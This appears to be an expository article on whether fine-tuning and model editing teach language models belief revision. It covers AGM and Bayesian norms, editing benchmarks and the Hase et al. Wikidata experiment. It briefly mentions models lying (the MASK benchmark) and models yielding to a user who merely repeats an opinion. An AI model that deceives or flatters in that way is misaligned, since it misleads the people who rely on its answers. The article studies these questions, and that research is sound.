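# Can fine-tuning on input-output pairs teach a language model to revise its beliefs?

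## What it would mean for a model to revise a belief

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Most of what it can state about the world comes from its training text, and some of that is wrong or goes out of date. Developers can change an answer by training the finished model a little further on prompts paired with the answers they want. When people take in a new fact, they usually change more than one opinion. Someone who hears that a friend has moved to Lisbon also stops expecting to meet that friend at the corner shop. Philosophers and computer scientists call this belief revision and have fairly exact theories of how to do it well. Researchers disagree about whether further training produces anything like it in a language model. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) asked why a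 small amount of training on inputs and outputs should start a revision process inside the model at all.

### How a few examples change a model

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the example of "The quick brown fox", after which the token "jumps" should get the highest probability. In pre-training, developers first train a model on this task using an enormous body of unlabelled text. They then adapt it by fine-tuning or prompting (Xiao and Zhu, *Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025).

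Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, is more of the same task on chosen examples. Each example is an input-output pair: a prompt x and the answer y that the developer wants for it. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)]

where y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the answer. The sum equals the negative logarithm of a single quantity, the probability of the whole answer given the prompt, and *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models* (2025) states it in that form. Take the prompt "Beyoncé's latest album is" and treat the title "Cowboy Carter" as one token. A model that gives the title a probability of 1% has a loss of about 4.6 on this pair. At 90% the loss is about 0.1.

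To get from one to the other, the training program computes the gradient, which records for every weight in the network how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. It then moves all the weights a small distance the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of L

with η, the learning rate, setting the size of the step. Changing one fact often takes no more than 20 to 40 such steps, according to Hase and colleagues. The loss for the Beyoncé pair contains one prompt and one answer. No term in it refers to Beyoncé's earlier albums, or to who tops the charts. If answers about those things move as well, they move because some of the same weights produce them.

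Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources in a large model. LoRA, introduced by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) in *LoRA*, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix W₀ becomes W₀ + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a square matrix 12,288 numbers on a side, W₀ holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A of rank 4 (four columns and four rows) hold about 98,000 between them. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but falls behind once the data exceed what the added matrices can hold. Even when the two methods score similarly, they can leave very different structure in the weight matrices, as Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025)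 found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, so a result on belief from one method may not hold for the other.

Model editing applies this sort of training, or a more targeted change to the weights, to one fact at a time. Researchers write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Beyoncé, latest album, Cowboy Carter), and change the weights until a prompt about the subject and relation yields the new object. But their stated goal is for the model to adopt the new fact and keep the rest of its knowledge consistent with it, which is why Hase and colleagues regard editing as belief revision.

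### Two standards for revising well

The older formal standard deals with beliefs that someone holds outright. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and it goes by their initials, AGM. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets it out, a belief state is a set of sentences K that already contains everything that follows from it. Expansion adds a sentence p and whatever follows. Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough others that the remainder no longer implies it. Revision combines the two:

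K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To revise its beliefs to include a new claim p, a reasoner first gives up whatever implies that p is false, then adds p. The resulting beliefs must include p and be consistent (unless p contradicts itself), and the reasoner should give up as little as possible.

Logic alone seldom determines which beliefs to give up. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, so that a single observation is given up before a law of nature. The encyclopedia gives an example of two people who hold the same relevant beliefs but should revise them differently. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. Both then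 learn that the party will oppose it. Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy and Bob no longer does, and both have revised correctly. Anyone testing whether a language model revises correctly therefore needs to know what its answers before an edit were based on, because those answers alone don't determine what it should answer afterwards.

The other standard deals with credences, degrees of belief written as probabilities between 0 and 1. When a reasoner learns s, Bayes' rule replaces each old credence p(x) with a new one:

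p′(x) = p(s & x) / p(s)

The new credences are the posterior. A coin example needs two lines:

If a coin is as likely to be two-headed as fair, then before the toss p(heads) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. After it lands heads, p′(two-headed) = 0.5 / 0.75, or about 0.67.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the same operation as a procedure. A reasoner sets the probability of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then scales up the other probabilities by a common factor until they sum to one. This preserves the ratios between the remaining probabilities.

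The best-known argument that credences should behave like this is about betting. Suppose someone has credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, and treats a bet that pays $100 as worth $100 times the credence. That person will pay $75 for a bet on the claim and $30 for a bet on its negation. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the person loses $5 whatever happens. A related argument supports Bayes' rule itself. The betting argument assumes a link between belief and willingness to bet that some people plainly lack (they may hate gambling), and other defences start from accuracy instead. Hase and colleagues treat Bayesian reasoning as the gold standard for revision. They add that it can be used to judge a revision only relative to prior credences, and that they knew of no editing study that had taken a model's priors into account.

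AGM handles withdrawn evidence with an operation called contraction, but Bayes' rule has no equivalent. Once a reasoner has conditioned on s, the credence in s is 1, and no later use of the rule can lower it. An experimenter who wants a Bayesian answer to withdrawn evidence therefore has to describe the evidence from the start as a report that might be unreliable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes learning something new about an unchanged world from learning that the world has changed. When Beyoncé releases an album, the world changes, and the old answer to "What is Beyoncé's latest album?" was correct until then. A typical requested edit, "The Space Needle is in London", could be either kind. If someone moved the tower, the model should still believe that it used to be in Seattle, but if the old belief was a mistake, the model should give that up too. An input-output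 pair does not specify which the editor meant.

### Three things "installing a revision process" can mean

The claim that fine-tuning has taught a model to revise its beliefs could be about the model's stored knowledge. On this reading, the trained fact serves as the evidence, the revision happens during training, and the test is whether other beliefs in the weights have shifted to fit. For example, a researcher could check whether the model, after the Beyoncé edit, also answers correctly when asked how many albums Beyoncé has released.

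The question could instead be about the skill of interpreting evidence. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use, new information arrives in the prompt, and the model should adjust its answer by as much as that information warrants. Training would have to teach this from worked cases, roughly as a statistics course does. What the model has stored about Beyoncé or the Space Needle would not need to change.

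The claim could also be that one round of training changes how later rounds affect the model. For example, a model might absorb later documents more readily when they resemble sources that proved informative earlier. Researchers call this kind of effect meta-learning.

Weighing the evidence in a prompt and keeping stored facts consistent after an edit are separate abilities. A model could weigh evidence flawlessly and still store an edited fact as an isolated string, with no effect on related facts. A model whose stored facts stay consistent after an edit might still be easy to mislead with a bad argument in the prompt. The claim that fine-tuning can teach belief revision might therefore be true of prompts and false of stored facts, and quite a lot of the apparent disagreement between experiments probably comes from failing to distinguish the two.

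### Telling a process from a changed output

Asking the training question again shows very little about whether the model revised a belief, since training raised the probability of that answer. Editing researchers call success on this question reliability. They also measure generality, which *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) defines as accuracy on rewordings of the same question. A model can pass both tests just by learning to output a new string for a group of similar prompts.

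A harder test checks downstream facts, whose truth or probability should change along with the edited one. Editing papers often call this portability. An item in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) asks in which country the music genre played by Hamid Drake was created. Answering takes two facts, the genre and its birthplace, so a model that had merely memorised a new sentence would have trouble. Downstream tests also have a weakness, because someone has to decide what the right answers are. Hase and colleagues point out that if a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian or both something else, and there is no agreed way to say how probable each should become.

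Revising a belief should leave unrelated answers unchanged. This property is called locality, and editing papers measure it as the share of irrelevant questions that get the same answer before and after the edit. For Hamid Drake, the locality item is just a question about what type of music Drake plays. AGM's basic rules do not require locality. When a new sentence contradicts old beliefs, the rules allow a reasoner to discard every old belief and keep only the new sentence and its consequences, so logicians have added further conditions to protect beliefs unrelated to the new sentence.

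A model should keep a conclusion that loses one source of support but still has another. For example, if a rule shortlists anyone with a degree or five years' experience, a candidate who seemed to have both still qualifies when the degree turns out to be fake. A model that drops the candidate has treated the retraction as a cue to change its answer, without checking what else supported it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) reports a tendency for models to change answers that are still justified.

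A Bayesian should end up with the same beliefs whatever order the evidence arrives in. Each observation sets the probability of the possibilities it rules out to zero and rescales the rest, so two observations leave the possibilities compatible with both, in their original ratios, whichever came first. A series of gradient steps is not guaranteed to give the same result in a different order. Order-independence is a suitable test when the pieces of evidence can be true together. When two inputs contradict each other, AGM revision keeps the later one, so order determines which is believed, and Bayes' rule cannot process the pair.

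To count as revision, a change in an answer must also come from the evidence. *BeliefShift* (2026) distinguishes revision, which external evidence causes, from drift, in which a model's own bias moves the belief without new information. A familiar example of drift is a model giving way to a user who merely repeats an opinion. Irrelevant material is a useful control because, under Bayes' rule, it doesn't change a credence. The models in *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) were confident and accurate when given evidence that fitted the question, and responded with low confidence when the evidence was irrelevant.

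Transfer is improvement on a kind of task that was absent from the training data. If a model trained on coin tosses also handles medical test results sensibly, it has learned more than how coin problems look. Transfer matters because any fixed list of related questions could be added to the training set, and a model could then pass by memorising the answers. Distinguishing memorisation from belief revision therefore requires questions that the training did not cover.

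These tests all measure behaviour. The remaining one examines the model's internal state, usually with a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). If a probe can recover the correct posterior, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it when it answers. To find out whether it does, researchers have to alter the internal quantity and check whether the answer changes to match.

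### Whether there are beliefs to revise

Hase and colleagues describe three views of what a language model is, and a failed edit means something different under each. If the model is like an agent with a single view of the world, an edit that fails to spread is a fault, either in the editing method or in the model's ability to stay consistent. On the second view, a model trained on the writing of millions of people is a simulator of many agents. It has no beliefs of its own and represents those of whichever author the text suggests, so an edit made without context may change what one of these agents would say and leave the others alone. On the third view, the model is more like a database that isn't meant to be consistent, so contradictions are the responsibility of the people who filled it. Developers also train models on human ratings of their answers, which rewards truthful and consistent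 answers to some extent and so makes the models more like single agents. How much more was unknown when Hase and colleagues wrote.

Later evidence has made the agent view easier to hold, at least for strong models. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, found that larger models pass checks for consistency across related questions more often. The most direct study is by Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked 16 questions, among them direct requests for a probability, bets at stated odds, and decisions with stated costs for each kind of mistake. They then tried to explain all the answers to a case with one number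 z, the supposed degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision their model is

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z), with β above zero

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z), and α and β belong to the question and stay the same across cases. So a higher z must always make "yes" more likely. From some of a model's answers they inferred z, and from z they predicted the rest. For the most capable models the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse, and often changed their decisions when the same choice appeared as a bet instead of a threshold.

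This is good evidence that a strong model's answers to a given case all reflect one belief-like quantity. It is not yet evidence of revision, because a reasoner can be perfectly coherent at each moment and still change its mind badly. Smolin and Wilder accept that it also doesn't refute someone who grants the predictions but declines to call the quantity a belief.

They also tested whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single conversation. They had two models begin reasoning about each case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly from each beginning. Roughly half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which beginning the model used. Some of what looks like a model's belief therefore exists only within a particular conversation. Evidence in a prompt affects that part, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights that all conversations share.

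Measuring a credence is also difficult because a model can express one in two ways. In an example from Hase and colleagues, a model that is 80% confident about the Beyoncé album could assign 80% probability to the output "Cowboy Carter", or it could assign 100% probability to the output "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it". Raising the token probability to 0.95 to make the model 95% confident may leave its stated confidence unchanged. Conversely, training the model to always write the sentence with "80% sure" in it also pushes the probability of the title toward 1, so the token probabilities would wrongly suggest that the model has no doubt. Hase and colleagues did not think anyone could yet tell how a given model expresses its confidence. Smolin and Wilder have since found that in the best models, a single stated probability has over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined,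 which is a fair argument for measuring credence by asking the model. In weak models, the stated probability is much less reliable.

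## One edited fact in a small model with known correct answers

Hase and colleagues published their doubt about fine-tuning in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, as one of twelve open problems with model editing. They also built a small artificial world where they could calculate exactly what a model should believe after an edit, and compared that with what an edited model did.

### The argument from static data

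If a model has a single set of beliefs that aims at the truth, some setting of its weights should correspond to the same model having accepted a new fact and adjusted its other beliefs to fit. An editor only has to find that setting. Hase and colleagues doubt that a few gradient steps will find it, because those steps are only more next-token prediction. Pre-training and training on human ratings both use fixed datasets. Neither requires the model to take in new information about the world as time passes, so neither teaches it how. More training of the same kind is therefore unlikely to draw on an ability to revise beliefs.

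The argument is weak where it infers that a model never learned to revise its beliefs because training never required it. A fixed body of text can describe people changing their minds. Newspaper archives contain corrections, and a detective novel may reveal that an alibi was false. To predict what the characters say next, a model has to stop treating the alibi as sound. *LMEnt* (2025) gives some evidence that static text can teach a model to respond to new information in a prompt. Its experiments used prompts that stated a changed fact, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and then asked a one-billion-parameter model for that fact. At the first saved stage of training, the model gave the new answer 58 to 78% of the time. After about one pass through the training text, it gave the new answer less often for facts with strong associations. The model could have succeeded by copying a word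 from the previous sentence, so this is only weak evidence of anything like reasoning.

The argument is stronger when it concerns changes to the weights. During an edit, the training program calculates the changes, and the model has no chance to check them against its existing beliefs. Pre-training never scores a model on how a single training step affects the other facts it has learned. In a companion paper, *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) describe an edit as an external modification of the model. They conclude that Bayes' rule does not yet apply to language models as a norm, because nobody has made clear what counts as evidence for a language model. They do think that a model tuned for truthfulness should have coherent beliefs after an edit, however it came to have them. Someone editing a model can therefore require coherent beliefs without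 assuming that the model reasoned its way to them.

A coherent result might also arise because related facts share internal structure. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, fine-tuned eleven models of 2 to 27 billion parameters on invented relations. In one, every place in a novel has an animal as its emblem, and places on the same continent have the same animal. The training examples never mentioned continents. A model that learned that the emblem of Paris was a crab was more likely to give Munich a crab too if a linear probe could easily read the continent from the model's activations before fine-tuning. Across 70 relations, the probe's accuracy correlated with the model's success on new cases at between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model.

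Gradient steps can thus have orderly effects on questions outside the training set, even though nobody trained the models to produce those effects. However, the emblems contradicted nothing the models believed, so the models learned something new without having to give up an old belief. Hase and colleagues also qualify their argument, noting that models sometimes learn to rely on more informative sources during fine-tuning. The argument shows that standard training does not directly teach revision, but whether models learn it anyway is an empirical question.

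### What a single pair leaves out

An experiment on belief revision needs correct answers to compare the model's answers with, and these are hard to get for real facts. The edit that made Obama and Trudeau compatriots is consistent with several possible worlds, as are many edits that declare a true statement false. The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1979 looking for the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is.

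Even an edit with a definite answer can have uncertain consequences. Suppose a model learns that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate. The probability it assigns to the species being venomous should probably change, but few people could say by how much, and experts might disagree. If half the experts said 5% and half said 60%, averaging their estimates would not help much, because hardly any of them would agree with the average.

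A single pair also lacks context. Someone who hears that the Space Needle is in London hears it from a particular person in a particular conversation, and can take both into account. An editing algorithm gets only the prompt and the answer, with no source or supporting evidence. The pair doesn't indicate whether the claim is a well-documented correction or a rumour, which should affect related beliefs differently. It also doesn't indicate whether the model should accept the claim at all. Developers want a model to accept their corrections and doubt falsehoods from untrustworthy users, but the pair is identical in both cases. Hase and colleagues therefore consider the editing problem underdefined. If a model fails to adjust its other answers after such an edit, that may be a reasonable response to a vague request.

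Real training text also makes belief revision hard to test. Hofweber and colleagues point out that a model trained on the internet has learned from text full of contradictions. If the model contradicts itself, it may be revising its beliefs badly, or it may have learned its training text well. To tell which, experimenters need to control the training text, which in practice means writing it themselves and training a model from scratch.

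### A world built from Wikidata

Hase and colleagues began with Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and things. They kept 100,000 facts about 47,000 subjects, using ten relations, and made five of the relations depend on the other five. For example, a person's place of education affects their likely occupation, and place of birth affects citizenship. Some pairs are odder, such as a subject's sport affecting its time zone. About 20% of the facts depended on another known fact in this way, and the model had to memorise the rest as basic facts.

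A program turned these facts into simple sentences such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". For each subject and relation, it wrote ten sentences, choosing the objects at random but using the correct one at least six times. The corpus was therefore noisy, but every question had a clear majority answer. The program also wrote sentences that called a claim true or false, and sentences that joined or negated claims with "and", "or" and "not". The corpus contained 204 million tokens.

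The experimenters trained a transformer, the standard type of language model, on this corpus. It had 83 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model went through the corpus about five times and memorised more than 90% of the facts. The experimenters then chose 5,000 test edits, about half of which contradicted the corpus and half of which reinforced it.

Each edit used LoRA of rank 1, the smallest possible, and 40 gradient steps to raise the probability of the new object after the subject and relation. The researchers chose this method because earlier studies had found it competitive with ROME, a well-known technique that locates and rewrites the weights behind a fact.

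### Calculating the correct belief

A separate program, a Categorical-Dirichlet model, supplied the correct answers. "Categorical" means that a question has one answer from a list, such as one school out of several. A Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about how probable each item on the list is. In this case it has a simple effect: the program behaves as if it had already seen every candidate once, and then counts sentences. For a subject s and relation r, the probability of object o is

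p(o | s, r) = (1 + c(o)) / (K + N)

where c(o) is the number of sentences that give o as the answer, N is the number of sentences giving any answer, and K is the number of candidates.

A second formula handles dependent facts. Let r be an upstream relation such as "educated at", with possible objects u, and let q be the relation that depends on it, such as "occupation", with possible objects d. Then

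p(d | s, q) = Σ p(d | q, r, u) × p(u | s, r)

with the sum running over every u. In words, the program takes each school that the person might have attended, finds how common the occupation is among people from that school, and averages these figures according to how likely each school is.

The program also had to estimate each school's occupation rates from noisy data. If 80% of the sentences about Arthur Green's education named Harvard and 20% named Yale, it counted 80% of Green's recorded occupations toward Harvard's rates and 20% toward Yale's.

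An invented example shows what an edit should do. A corpus contains ten sentences about where Mary studied. Nine name school A, one names school B and none names school C. With one imaginary sighting added for each, the probabilities are 10/13, 2/13 and 1/13. Suppose that 10% of people from A are politicians, 20% of those from B and 70% of those from C. Before the edit, the probability that Mary is a politician is

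0.1 × 10/13 + 0.2 × 2/13 + 0.7 × 1/13 ≈ 0.16

An editor now asserts that Mary studied at C, and the program counts this as 1,000 new sightings. The probability of C rises from 1/13 to 1001/1013, or about 0.99. The probability that Mary is a politician becomes

0.1 × 10/1013 + 0.2 × 2/1013 + 0.7 × 1001/1013 ≈ 0.69

Nobody told the program anything about Mary's job. Its estimate rose because it had learned how jobs depend on schools.

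The number 1,000 represents the strength of the evidence, which an ordinary editing request leaves out. Hase and colleagues also defined a second option, the smallest weight that raises the probability of the edited fact to at least 0.95, and used it in all their published results. For Mary, that weight would be 227 sightings, and the probability that she is a politician would be 0.67. Only the Bayesian program received the weight, while the language model was trained for 40 steps on the prompt and the new answer.

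### What the edits changed

On the exact prompt used in training, every edited model gave the new answer. Answers about other subjects hardly changed. But when the Bayesian program's answer to a question that depended on the edited fact changed, the edited model gave the new correct answer only 1% of the time.

The table compares the model with the Bayesian program before and after editing. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the two preferred the same answer. The errors in the next two rows are average distances between their probabilities, so 0 would be a perfect match. The last four rows measure how far the model's probabilities were from satisfying a logical rule.

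| Measure | All edits, before → after | Edits that should change a dependent answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the edited prompt | 96% → 100% | 90% → 100% |
| Accuracy on a dependent fact about the same subject | 93% → 76% | 97% → 1% |
| Accuracy on the same relation for another subject | 92% → 91% | 91% → 90% |
| Error on the edited prompt | 0.23 → 0.05 | 0.20 → 0.04 |
| Error on the dependent fact | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.34 → 0.59 |
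| Inconsistency between a fact and its true/false sentence | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.38 → 0.53 |
| Inconsistency for "not" | 0.22 → 0.23 | 0.22 → 0.23 |
| Inconsistency for "and" | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.34 → 0.34 |
| Inconsistency for "or" | 0.21 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.22 |

Accuracy on dependent facts was 76% overall but only 1% when the edit required the dependent answer to change. The overall figure is much higher because most edits required no such change. If the edits didn't affect accuracy where no change was needed, about 18% of cases required one. In those cases, the model was nearly always right before the edit and nearly always wrong afterwards, as would happen if it kept its old answer. Testing only the edited prompt and other subjects would have made the method look excellent.

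In one edit, Hase and colleagues changed Grace Stone Coates's place of education from "scions", the label in the corpus, to San Salvador University. According to the Bayesian program, Coates's most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician. The model gave the new university as its answer after the edit, but it did not change the occupation accordingly. It also did not accept as true the sentence stating that Coates was educated at San Salvador University.

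Some edits corrected facts that the model had failed to learn. Accuracy on the edited prompts rose from 0 to 100%, and accuracy on the dependent facts fell only from 100% to 97%. The model had little to revise after these seemingly more successful edits, because its dependent answers were already correct.

### How much the 1% figure proves

For a model to change a person's occupation when their school changes, it must have based the occupation on the school. This model may instead have memorised each occupation separately, since the corpus stated the occupations outright, usually several times, and the model read the corpus about five times. A simple check would have been to leave some people's occupations out of the corpus and see whether the model could predict them from their schools, but Hase and colleagues report no such test. The test matters because Mehri and Schütze found, in the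 work on emblems, that a model can recall a relation accurately and still be unable to use it in learning a new one.

The Bayesian standard is also more demanding than it first appears, because its second formula has no term for what the corpus says about a person's own occupation. Those sentences count only towards the general record of what people from each school do. So when the edit moves Coates to another university, the program stops using the producer sentences as evidence about Coates and predicts an occupation from the record of people who went to the new university. This is correct in the artificial world, where the program that wrote the corpus chose the occupation in each sentence according to the person's school and gave nobody a fixed occupation. But a reader who didn't know this, and who had seen Coates described as a producer six or more times, could reasonably go on believing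 it after hearing about the different university. In the steel subsidy example, Abe was right to keep his belief about Ms. Smith's vote for a similar reason.

Hase and colleagues accept that their Bayesian program was one of many possible choices. They gave it the correct list of dependencies, whereas the language model had to learn them from text. A different program might have had to infer which relations depend on which, or might have been built on the assumption that people from Harvard and Yale have similar occupations. The 1% figure is therefore solid evidence that the edits did not spread along the dependencies the experimenters built in, but weaker evidence that the model was irrational given what it had learned.

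The true/false result is harder to excuse, because a model that gives San Salvador University as the answer ought to rate the sentence stating that answer as true, whatever it believes about occupations. However, the model's probability for an answer and its probability that the matching sentence was true already differed by 0.40 on average before the edit, so a change to one was unlikely to carry over to the other. Hase and colleagues say that the model apparently never learned what the logical words mean. The test for "and" is also imperfect, because it multiplies the probabilities of the two claims, which is correct only when the claims are independent. This probably made little difference, because the experimenters paired each edited claim with a random one.

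Hofweber and colleagues described the same line of work more favourably. They said the model's probabilities seemed to follow the degree of incoherence in its training text, which suggests some pressure towards coherence before any editing. The published figures give this only limited support, because even before an edit the model's probabilities were about 0.24 away from the Bayesian ones.

Part of that gap may come from the Bayesian formula rather than the model. In Mary's case, a model that learned the corpus frequencies perfectly would assign school A a probability of 0.9. The formula gives 0.77 because it adds an imaginary sighting for each school. The same difference could explain the small error that remains on edited prompts. If training brought the model to almost 100% while the Bayesian program gave about 95%, they would differ by roughly the 0.05 error in the table.

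The experiment also used only one editing method at one strength. Other methods train on several wordings of a fact, which was impossible here because the artificial language had only one way to state each fact. The experimenters did not train a second model on a corpus in which facts changed over time and later documents reflected the consequences. Without that comparison, the result is consistent with the argument about static data but cannot show that static data caused the failure.

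Hase and colleagues say that a larger model might do better, and that they built their testbed to make such comparisons possible. But size alone may not be enough. In tests of pretrained models, *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that updates made correct answers wrong up to five steps away from the changed fact, and that this long-range damage was more persistent in larger models.

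### Later experiments with small models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a larger model on the same corpus. Niu (2026) ran the closest later test in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, also training small models from scratch on an artificial set of facts. The answers to Niu's questions were certain rather than probable. Suppose Mira works for a company based in Oslo. If an edit gives her a new employer based in Lima, the model should answer "Lima" to the two-step question "In which city is Mira's employer based?" Niu counted only edits that had succeeded on the direct question about the employer, and only two-step questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit.

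In an ordinary transformer, the edit carried over to the two-step question 0 to 3% of the time, depending on the training run. This model had learned the two-step questions in its training data but did little better than chance on new combinations of facts. It had probably memorised the two-step answers, in which case changing Mira's employer would not change the stored answer, "Oslo". The model that Hase and colleagues edited may have failed for the same reason.

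Memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. Niu also tested a looped transformer, which passes its input through the same few layers several times. It answered new combinations well above chance, so it had learned to put separate facts together, but edits still carried over only 4 to 30% of the time. Edits carried over 71 to 96% of the time in models with a separate memory that the network reads several times while producing an answer, including one model without a loop.

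Niu traced how the looped version with a memory answers a two-step question. The model looks up the first fact, then uses the result to look up the second. Both lookups use the same stored facts as the direct questions do. The model therefore works out the city of Mira's employer afresh each time, so changing the employer changes the city. It has no separate belief about the city to revise. This suggests that an edit can have the right consequences without any revision process, provided the model derives those consequences when asked and has not stored them. A drawback is that facts sharing a section of the memory with the edited fact changed far more often than unrelated ones.

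Niu wrote the new facts directly into chosen weights, using a method modelled on ROME, and did not fine-tune on input-output pairs. The experiment is therefore more relevant to how a model stores facts than to how gradient steps change them. Niu also edited different places in different model designs, although the edits to the ordinary and looped transformers always succeeded on the direct question.

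Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, checked whether their model had learned how its facts fitted together before they edited it, which the Wikidata experiment did not do. They arranged 2,048 entities in three separate rings and trained a two-layer transformer on facts about which entity lies one to four places from another. They then asked about relationships that the training data had never stated directly. For example, if entity 12 is one place clockwise from entity 7, then entity 7 is one place anticlockwise from entity 12. The model had clearly learned these connections. It got 94 to 99% of these questions right and 79 to 94% of questions that combined two relations, and its activations reproduced the ring shape.

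Using ROME to correct one fact the model had got wrong reduced the model's accuracy on facts from training by about 22 percentage points on average. When the experimenters replaced a correct answer with the entity next to it, accuracy on the other rings fell by only about 2 points, but it fell by about 67 points when the new answer was two places away.

Some errors on the edited ring are hard to interpret because moving one entity contradicts many other facts, and several rearrangements could restore consistency. This is the problem of many possible worlds again. But the other two rings had nothing to do with the edited fact, so any loss of accuracy there was damage. Accuracy fell further when the edit had distorted the model's internal map of the entities more.

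Nishi and colleagues found similar distortion with other editing methods. They also found it in Llama 3, a pretrained model with eight billion parameters, when they changed its facts about the order of the months. Its score on a general reasoning test fell more when the false answers were further from the true ones.

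## Edited facts and their consequences in large pretrained models

Hase and colleagues edited a small model trained only on artificial sentences. A large pretrained model is trained on an enormous amount of real text, from which it may have learned that a footballer who joins a club abroad usually moves house. In 2023 researchers began testing whether editing one fact in such a model also changes its related answers.

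### The first benchmarks

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced RippleEdits, a set of 4,000 edits to facts from Wikidata. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then answer that Prince is Carminowe's sibling, and that the founder of Paisley Park Records (who is Prince) has a sibling called Carminowe. It should still name Tyka Nelson as another sibling, and its answer about who Prince's mother is should not change. The test excluded edits that had failed on the direct question, and it also excluded related questions that the model could not answer before the edit.

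Three editing methods, including ROME, averaged 38 to 66% accuracy, depending on the model and the set of facts. Questions that only use another name for the subject raise these averages, because accuracy on them never fell below about 87%. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, correctly answered only 27% of the questions that needed a logical inference and 38% of those that combined two facts. After ROME edits to the larger GPT-J, accuracy on logical inferences was 54% for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on a popular subject.

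Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 wrong answers that LLaMA gave after ROME edits. Only about a fifth repeated the old answer. Another 45% were something like "unknown", and the rest named the wrong thing or were unrelated text. The small Wikidata model had apparently kept its old answers, but an edit to a large pretrained model can also disturb related answers without correcting them.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that focuses on questions that require chaining two to four facts. In one item, an editor changes WALL-E's creator from Andrew Stanton to James Watt and moves the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The question is where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. Before the edits, the answer is Emeryville, where Pixar is based. Afterwards, it should be Beijing, because Watt worked for the university.

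Before editing, GPT-J could recall every separate fact in these chains but correctly answered only 40.5% of the chained questions. After ROME edits, it recalled 88% of the new facts but correctly answered only 7.4% of the chained questions. Fine-tuning scored lowest, at 1.5%, but this partly reflects poor training, since the fine-tuned model recalled only 47% of the new facts. The 40.5% baseline matters for all the results, because a model that often fails to combine facts it learned in pre-training is unlikely to do better with an edited one.

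### Learning that A is B without learning that B is A

Some consequences of a fact are indisputable. If Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time", then the director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) invented Barrington and other celebrities and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them. Some sentences put the name first and others put the description first. Each group contained 30 facts, each worded in 30 ways.

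When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model gave the correct name for 96.7% of descriptions, but the correct description for only 0.1% of names. When the name came first, it gave the correct description for 50% of names, but never the correct name for a description. Given a description, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Training on more data did not help, nor did adding other facts in both orders so that the model could learn the pattern.

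This failure is harder to excuse than most failed edits because there is only one possible answer, unlike in the case of Obama and Trudeau, and the model had no earlier belief about Barrington to give up. But the training loss explains it well. In "Daphne Barrington is the director of…", each term of the loss scores a word given the words before it, so no term rewards the model for producing "Daphne Barrington" after the film's title.

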